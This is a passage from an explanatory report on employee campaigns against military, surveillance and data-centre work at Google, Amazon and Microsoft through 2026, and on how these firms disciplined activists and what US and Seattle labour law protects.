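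These signers were among the scarcest workers in the industry, so the outcome counts against any simple version of Belfield's hypothesis. Scarce talent matters less when the customer has other suppliers. *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, called avoiding dependence on one vendor a priority. Anthropic's case is stronger evidence, because the company itself refused the Pentagon's terms. The refusal caused the Pentagon some months of work, but *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September officials expected to finish moving all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October.

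The other factor in Belfield's account, commitment to act together, had weakened. The Maven letter attracted about six times as many signatures from a smaller workforce. Google's managers also risked losing more in 2026 than a contract worth a few million dollars, because the Pentagon had become a major AI customer and had just shown how it would treat a supplier that refused.

Google did turn down one military project that year. In February it left a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice controls for swarms of autonomous drones. It cited a lack of resources, but records seen by Bloomberg showed that the decision followed an internal ethics review. The withdrawal came more than two months before the employees' letter, so the letter can't have caused it. The protests of 2018 may still have had some effect after the pledge was gone, if they contributed to the review process.

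### Resignations from Google DeepMind

In 2019 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said researchers should "vote with their feet" because there were not enough of them to meet demand. At least two DeepMind employees left because of the Pentagon deal.

Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) quoted Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objecting that Google "can't veto usage". In July, Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind* described how he had tried to stop the Pentagon deal from inside the company. He appealed to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and wrote a framework of red lines and oversight for government AI contracts. By his account, senior managers insisted that Google wouldn't cave in, and nobody evaluated his framework.

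Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, used sick leave and holiday to stop work when Google's deal became public, and formally resigned in October. In her resignation letter, she told colleagues that racing to deploy AI agents in present conditions would be "a net evil" (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She also objected to Nimbus, and before she resigned, a senior manager had refused her request to discuss it at a team meeting.

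Neither departure changed the contract. Liguori had been working on electricity grids, so her leaving did not directly slow the military work. Such resignations may still make it harder for Google to recruit, but that would take longer to show. In *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, Abdalla (2025) asked a handful of current and former Google and Microsoft activists to rank 37 kinds of action. They rated quitting among the riskiest and in the lower half for impact, although they thought resigning in protest was much more effective than resigning quietly.

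### Has Amazon met any demand in the AI letter?

By late November 2026 Amazon had met none of the three demands that AECJ made a year earlier.

Amazon has gone in the opposite direction on energy. Rosner-Uddin reports that it is developing a gas power plant in Pecos County, Texas, expected to emit about 33 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. That is roughly half the emissions the whole company reported for 2024. There is no sign of the working groups through which non-managers would share decisions about AI. Amazon also took on more military AI work by joining the Pentagon's May agreements.

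Amazon has made some concessions on data centres. It promised to invest more than $1 billion over five years in the communities that host them, and to stop using non-disclosure agreements with local officials. AECJ had asked for neither in its letter. ABC News' *Amazon to invest $1B into communities amid backlash against data center rollouts* (2026) presents the investment as a response to a growing backlash that included politicians. Politicians can delay or block a data centre, which gives them leverage that Amazon's staff lack.

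The closest thing to progress on surveillance is the end of Ring's planned partnership with Flock Safety. Amazon said the project would have taken more time and resources than expected and that the integration had never launched, according to Security Systems News' *Amazon Ring and Flock Safety cancel partnership*. Amazon kept its contracts with the immigration agencies.

### Are successes becoming rarer?

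Abdalla argues that tech workers win less often than they used to, because companies now punish activists more and sign contracts that staff pressure can't undo. The Nimbus terms are good evidence for the second point. Google's reversal between 2018 and 2026 also fits the argument.

The paper's data can't show this, though. Abdalla searched US newspapers up to March 2025 for reports about workers at Google and Microsoft, but not Amazon, and found 153 actions, most often anonymous leaks and passive internal protests such as petitions. The number of reported actions peaked in the late 2010s and then fell, but Abdalla acknowledges that newspapers may have lost interest. The data also don't measure how often the workers succeeded.

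The early record of employee campaigns was less impressive than it now seems. Google employees won their campaign against Project Maven, and Google later dropped Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China that staff had also opposed. Over the same period, Microsoft employees lost their campaigns over ICE, JEDI and HoloLens. Microsoft partially withdrew from Israel a month after Abdalla's paper. There have been so few wins at any time that one or two cases could reverse the trend.

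Employees have had the most success when a contract was small or the evidence of misuse was specific, and when the company could leave without breaking an agreement. AI contracts with the military have become larger and more secret, so fewer of them now meet those conditions. Pi and colleagues likewise list the company's costs and benefits, and how easily people can attribute a harm, among the factors that decide disputes over AI.

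### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

Nadella's 2019 answer is still the main argument against these campaigns. Voters elect a government, which decides how to defend the country and answers to courts and legislators. Engineers at a software company hold no public office, and voters can't remove them. The 600 people who signed Google's letter may not even represent their colleagues. Employees with other politics could also use a staff veto, and they might stop a company from helping an ally under invasion.

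Workers can reply that refusing to build something is different from forbidding it. After Google left Maven, the Pentagon found other suppliers and kept the programme. Because suppliers are easy to replace, these protests are less effective, but they have also taken very little power away from elected governments.

They can also point out that democratic control of military AI is weak in practice. A promise to allow only lawful use restricts little where legislators have made few rules, and Axios reported in April 2026 that Congress had stalled on the subject. The public often can't see the contracts either. The Intercept had to sue for the records behind *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). Reis (2025) argues in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* that governments have reasons not to restrain companies that add to national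 power, and that pressure from AI workers should therefore complement regulation. This position paper doesn't test whether workers would restrain those companies any better.

The argument that voters, rather than employees, should decide about military contracts is weakest for Project Nimbus, Google and Amazon's cloud contract with the Israeli government. Most of the companies' American employees cannot vote in Israel, and neither can the Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank whom the Israeli army monitors.

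The democratic argument is convincing against employees who want to control how an army uses a system it has already bought. It is much less convincing against those who ask their own employer not to sell one, because a democracy doesn't normally require companies to take military contracts. In March 2026, AECJ and its allies took the question to elected politicians by asking Congress to ban AI for mass surveillance and autonomous killing.

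## How employers have punished activists and what the law protects

Most American tech workers can lose their jobs for criticising their employer. The constitutional right to free speech restrains the government, not private companies, and an employer can usually dismiss people for any reason that no specific law forbids.

Disputes at Amazon, Google and Microsoft have tended to follow the same course. When someone appears to break a company rule about what staff may say or do, managers issue a warning or open an investigation. They may then dismiss the worker, who may file a legal complaint. A year or more later, the two sides have settled or the case is still pending. Employers cite the rule and almost never say they dismissed someone for an opinion, so the two sides argue about whether the rule was the real reason.

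### Amazon's communications rule

Some Amazon employees told the National Observer (2020) that the company changed its rules in early September 2019 on what staff may tell journalists or post online. AECJ's members said the change came a day after they announced their climate walkout. Amazon replied that the policy wasn't new and that it had revised the approval process to make it easier for staff to speak in public.

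Human resources staff and company lawyers later questioned several members about their public comments on climate. Some said they received written warnings that Amazon would dismiss them if they continued to speak out. Emily Cunningham, a user experience designer, told Fortune (2020) that her notice accused her of speaking to the press or posting on social media without approval. She said she had discussed only public information. Amazon therefore applied its approval rule to more than trade secrets in her case.

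AECJ responded by getting hundreds of people to break the rule at once. In January 2020, 357 employees signed a post, deliberately without asking for permission. Amazon said it enforced its communications policy and would not let employees publicly disparage or misrepresent the company, but it didn't carry out the threat against the group. Although Amazon could dismiss two designers with little harm to itself, dismissing 357 people, many of them engineers, would have disrupted its work and brought it a great deal of bad publicity.

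When many employees break a company rule together, the organisers are less protected than the other participants, because the company can still single them out later and punish them for something else.

### The dismissal of Costa and Cunningham

Amazon dismissed Cunningham and Maren Costa, another designer and AECJ leader, in April 2020. By then the pandemic had begun and both had turned their attention to the safety of warehouse workers. They had offered to match donations to those workers and invited colleagues to an online discussion with some of them. Amazon said it dismissed them for repeatedly violating internal policies, and that the right to criticise working conditions did not bring "blanket immunity" from those policies.

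Tim Bray, a vice president at Amazon Web Services, resigned over the firing of Costa, Cunningham and warehouse activists. He estimated that leaving cost him more than $1 million in pay and shares.

In April 2021 the NLRB found merit in Costa and Cunningham's case, which was only the first stage of the process. When a worker files a charge, one of the board's regional offices investigates it. If the office finds merit and the employer won't settle, the agency issues a formal complaint, which goes to an administrative law judge and possibly to the board's members in Washington. Some supporters nonetheless treated the finding as a verdict. Christy Hoffman, head of the international union federation UNI, called it an "important decision" and said it was clear that Amazon had been breaking the law, Common Dreams (2021) reported.

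Amazon settled five months later, before a judge could rule. According to GeekWire, the two women said Amazon had to pay their lost wages and post a notice telling its tech and warehouse workers nationwide that it can't fire people for organising. The terms they described did not include getting their jobs back.

The settlement was a win for them, but it came almost a year and a half after Amazon dismissed two of AECJ's best-known leaders. Federal labour law also gives a company little financial reason to avoid such a case. The NLRB cannot fine an employer for an illegal dismissal. It can order reinstatement and back pay, minus whatever the worker has earned elsewhere in the meantime. A designer who quickly finds another well-paid job may be owed hardly anything.

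The case was one of many against Amazon. NBC News counted 37 labour cases filed against the company with the NLRB since February 2020. In March 2021 the agency had made a similar finding about retaliation against organisers at a warehouse in Queens.

### What protected concerted activity covers

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector employees, with or without a union, the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection." Two colleagues who complain about their pay are usually protected, and so is one person who speaks for a group. The law doesn't cover independent contractors or anyone who counts as a supervisor, which includes many senior staff at tech companies.

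The action must also concern the employees' interests as employees. The Supreme Court interpreted this requirement broadly in *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), holding that workers may support workers at other companies and appeal to legislators as well as to their own managers. But it added that some causes are too remote from people's working lives to qualify.

Costa and Cunningham had fairly strong legal protection when they spoke about warehouse safety, because they were supporting other Amazon workers over a clear workplace hazard. Amazon had earlier warned them for speaking about climate change, and their legal case would probably have been weaker if it had dismissed them then.

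Objections to a customer or a weapon face the same difficulty. A Google engineer who opposes Project Nimbus, the Israeli cloud contract, is mainly trying to protect Palestinians, and the contract may not affect the engineer's pay, hours or safety. The engineer can argue that being made to work on military technology is a working condition. That argument is more convincing from someone assigned to the project than from a colleague in advertising.

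In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of their station's programmes. The technicians were in a pay dispute, but the leaflets didn't mention it, and the court treated handing them out as disloyal. An employer could make the same argument against tech workers whose leaflets condemn its cloud service without mentioning working conditions.

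AECJ's AI letter probably gives its signers more legal protection than a letter about one military contract would, because it includes complaints about ordinary workplace matters (layoffs, output targets and compulsory use of AI) as well as deportation and drones.

### Three engineers and Seattle's data-centre moratorium

On 3 June 2026 three Amazon engineers who belong to AECJ spoke at Seattle City Council committee hearings on data centres. The city was considering a moratorium after developers proposed five large complexes. Darius Irani, Patrick Schloesser and Liesl Wigand each began by noting that the law protected them from retaliation.

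Schloesser, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, contrasted Amazon's reported $200 billion of capital spending that year with its job cuts. He told the committee that leaders at "my company" had cut 30,000 corporate jobs in eight months (Rogelberg, 2026, *'Big Tech is desperate'*). He wanted tech companies to match their energy use with renewable power and, whenever they made large layoffs, to pay a tax that would fund city jobs. Wigand, a senior software engineer, argued that local governments and residents should set the terms for new data centres.

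Amazon said it had no plans to build data centres inside the city. Its spokesperson, Margaret Callahan, also told Rogelberg that the company respected its colleagues' right to voice their opinions.

On 9 June the full council voted unanimously for a one-year emergency moratorium on new large data centres. More than 50 people had testified, so the engineers probably had little influence on the unanimous vote. The vote didn't block any Amazon project in Seattle, but Amazon builds data centres in many other places. Rogelberg reported that legislators in 14 states were considering bans, and Amazon's own engineers would be useful witnesses for supporters of those bans.

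About a week after the hearings, Amazon's employee relations staff called each of the three to a separate video meeting. According to their lawyers, the investigator said he was looking into a concern someone had raised about their testimony, and that the investigation could lead to discipline. Irani said the investigator repeated the same questions to try to get him to admit wrongdoing.

The two sides disagree about whether Amazon threatened to fire the engineers. According to GeekWire, the complaint alleges that Amazon told them they could lose their jobs, while Claims Journal's *Amazon Workers Say Data Center Testimony Prompted HR Calls* (2026) attributes that warning to only one of the three meetings. Amazon denied threatening anyone. It said the subject came up only in reply to a direct question and that AECJ had taken the answer out of context.

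Callahan said employees may talk about their working environment but may not speak as representatives of the company without approval. She said Amazon was investigating because, after a closer look at how the three "represented themselves, and how their comments were received by others", it thought they might have spoken "in their capacity as Amazonians". Amazon had not decided whether to take action.

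A company can reasonably stop staff from claiming to speak for it. But the second half of Callahan's test depends on other people's reactions, which a witness can't control. Journalists were likely to report that Amazon engineers had criticised data centres, however carefully the engineers introduced themselves.

The engineers' case has a weakness too. Their lawyers wrote that they had testified on their own time, from public information, and "made no mention of their employer". Schloesser's remark about "my company" seems to contradict that last claim. Still, saying where you work is different from claiming to speak for the firm, and nobody hearing an attack on Amazon's leaders would have mistaken it for Amazon's official position.

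### Seattle's protection of political ideology

AECJ took the dispute to the Seattle Office for Civil Rights on 18 June. Seattle is unusual in forbidding employers to discriminate over political ideology. Its ordinance defines political ideology broadly, as ideas about the purpose and conduct of government, and also protects related conduct that doesn't interfere with someone's job.

This suits the engineers much better than federal labour law does. They don't have to show that data centres affect their working conditions, or even that they acted together. One employee who gave an opinion on city planning could bring the same complaint. They do have to connect Amazon's treatment of them to their politics, and Amazon says it was enforcing a neutral rule about who speaks for the company. The best evidence of whether the rule is neutral would be how Amazon has treated employees who spoke publicly,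 without approval, in favour of something it supports.

The city office will investigate and decide whether there is reasonable cause to believe the allegations. Possible remedies include reinstatement, back pay and damages. Reinstatement and back pay would do little for people who still have their jobs, who would benefit most from an official finding that Amazon had no right to investigate them.

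By late November 2026, five months after the complaint, neither the city nor Amazon had announced an outcome. The investigation evidently hadn't silenced Irani, whom Rosner-Uddin still described as an Amazon engineer and quoted as saying that colleagues were ready to take risks for their convictions. It is impossible to measure how much the investigation discouraged others from testifying.

The ordinance also applies only in Seattle, so it doesn't cover Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond. California, where Google has its headquarters, prohibits employers from controlling their workers' political activities, but many states have no similar law.

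### Punishment for speech and for disruption

In 2019, two organisers of the Google Walkout described reprisals short of dismissal. Claire Stapleton said her managers at YouTube told her two months after the protest that she would lose half her team. She hired a lawyer, and Google reversed the demotion, but she said the atmosphere remained hostile. Meredith Whittaker said Google told her to give up her work on AI ethics if she wanted to stay. Google denied retaliating and said it often reorganised teams and reassigned people as its business needs changed. Both women left the company within months.

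The walkout was mainly about harassment and pay, so it fitted well within what labour law protects. But it was hard to prove that a change to someone's job was punishment for taking part, because companies often reorganise for other reasons.

Google dismissed employees much more openly in April 2024. Employees protesting against Nimbus held sit-ins at the company's offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, where they occupied the office of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. Police arrested nine people that evening. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and more than 20 others the following week, for a total of about 50 by the organisers' count.

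Google said the protesters had taken over office space, defaced property and physically prevented colleagues from working. The organisers replied that some of the people dismissed had only watched or talked to the protesters. Google said everyone it dismissed had been "personally and definitively involved" in disruption. Workers filed a charge with the NLRB, arguing that the protest was peaceful and concerned their working conditions.

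Even if they are right about the subject of the protest, the occupation is a legal problem. Since 1939, when the Supreme Court ruled against sit-down strikers who seized a metal plant, employers have been able to dismiss workers who take over company property, sometimes even when the employer broke the law first. A short, quiet sit-in may be different from seizing a factory. Bystanders have a much better case than the people who sat in Kurian's office.

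Microsoft's dismissals became easier to defend as the protests grew more disruptive. In October 2024 Hossam Nasr and Abdo Mohamed held a lunchtime vigil for Palestinians, and Microsoft dismissed them that evening. The two men compared the vigil to charity events that the company allowed. Microsoft said only that it had acted "in accordance with internal policy", so it is difficult to tell what they had done wrong apart from choosing a subject that the company disliked.

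In April 2025 Ibtihal Aboussad, an engineer, interrupted a speech by Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, at the company's 50th anniversary event. Vaniya Agrawal interrupted a later session. Microsoft dismissed Aboussad for misconduct, saying she could have raised her concerns privately and had aimed for maximum disruption. Agrawal had already resigned, and Microsoft ended her employment early. In May it dismissed Joe Lopez for shouting during a speech by its chief executive, Satya Nadella.

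Seven people occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, on 26 August 2025. Smith said two of them were current employees. Microsoft dismissed both, along with two more workers who had taken part in other protests on its campus that month. It cited serious breaches of policy and said the demonstrations had created safety concerns. A month later it withdrew some services from an Israeli military unit, but none of the four got their jobs back as part of that decision. A campaign can therefore make gains even when the workers who took the biggest risks lose their jobs.

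Amazon's main case over the Nimbus contract involved Ahmed Shahrour, a Palestinian engineer who worked on its Whole Foods business. The company suspended him in September 2025 after he criticised the contract in internal Slack channels. He then handed out leaflets near its headquarters. Amazon dismissed him in October, saying he had misused company resources by posting many messages about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict that had nothing to do with work.

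Companies have good reason to stop people from occupying offices, whatever they are protesting, and most employers would dismiss someone who did it. Slack posts and council testimony disrupt work far less. When a company punishes those too, employees have less reason to choose them, and someone who expects to be dismissed either way may choose the protest that gets more attention.

### A weaker labour board

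The NLRB could not decide cases for almost all of 2025 because President Trump dismissed one of its members, Gwynne Wilcox, in January, leaving it without the three members it needs for a quorum. Regional offices continued to investigate charges, but an employer that lost before a judge could appeal to a board that was unable to rule. The Senate restored the quorum in December 2025 by confirming two new members. The third member, David Prouty, had a term due to end in August 2026, and the board would then lose its quorum again unless another member was confirmed.

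Employers have also challenged the NLRB's structure. In August 2025 a federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi blocked the agency's cases against SpaceX and two other companies. The court thought the limits on a president's power to remove the agency's board members and judges were probably unconstitutional. Amazon has made similar arguments in its own litigation.

Companies can also restrict what people say after they leave, usually by offering severance pay in return for a promise not to criticise the firm. In 2023 the NLRB ruled that an employer breaks the law merely by offering most workers an agreement that broadly bans such criticism. But in February 2025 the agency's acting general counsel withdrew guidance on enforcing that ruling. A dismissed activist may therefore have to choose between several months' pay and the freedom to describe what happened.
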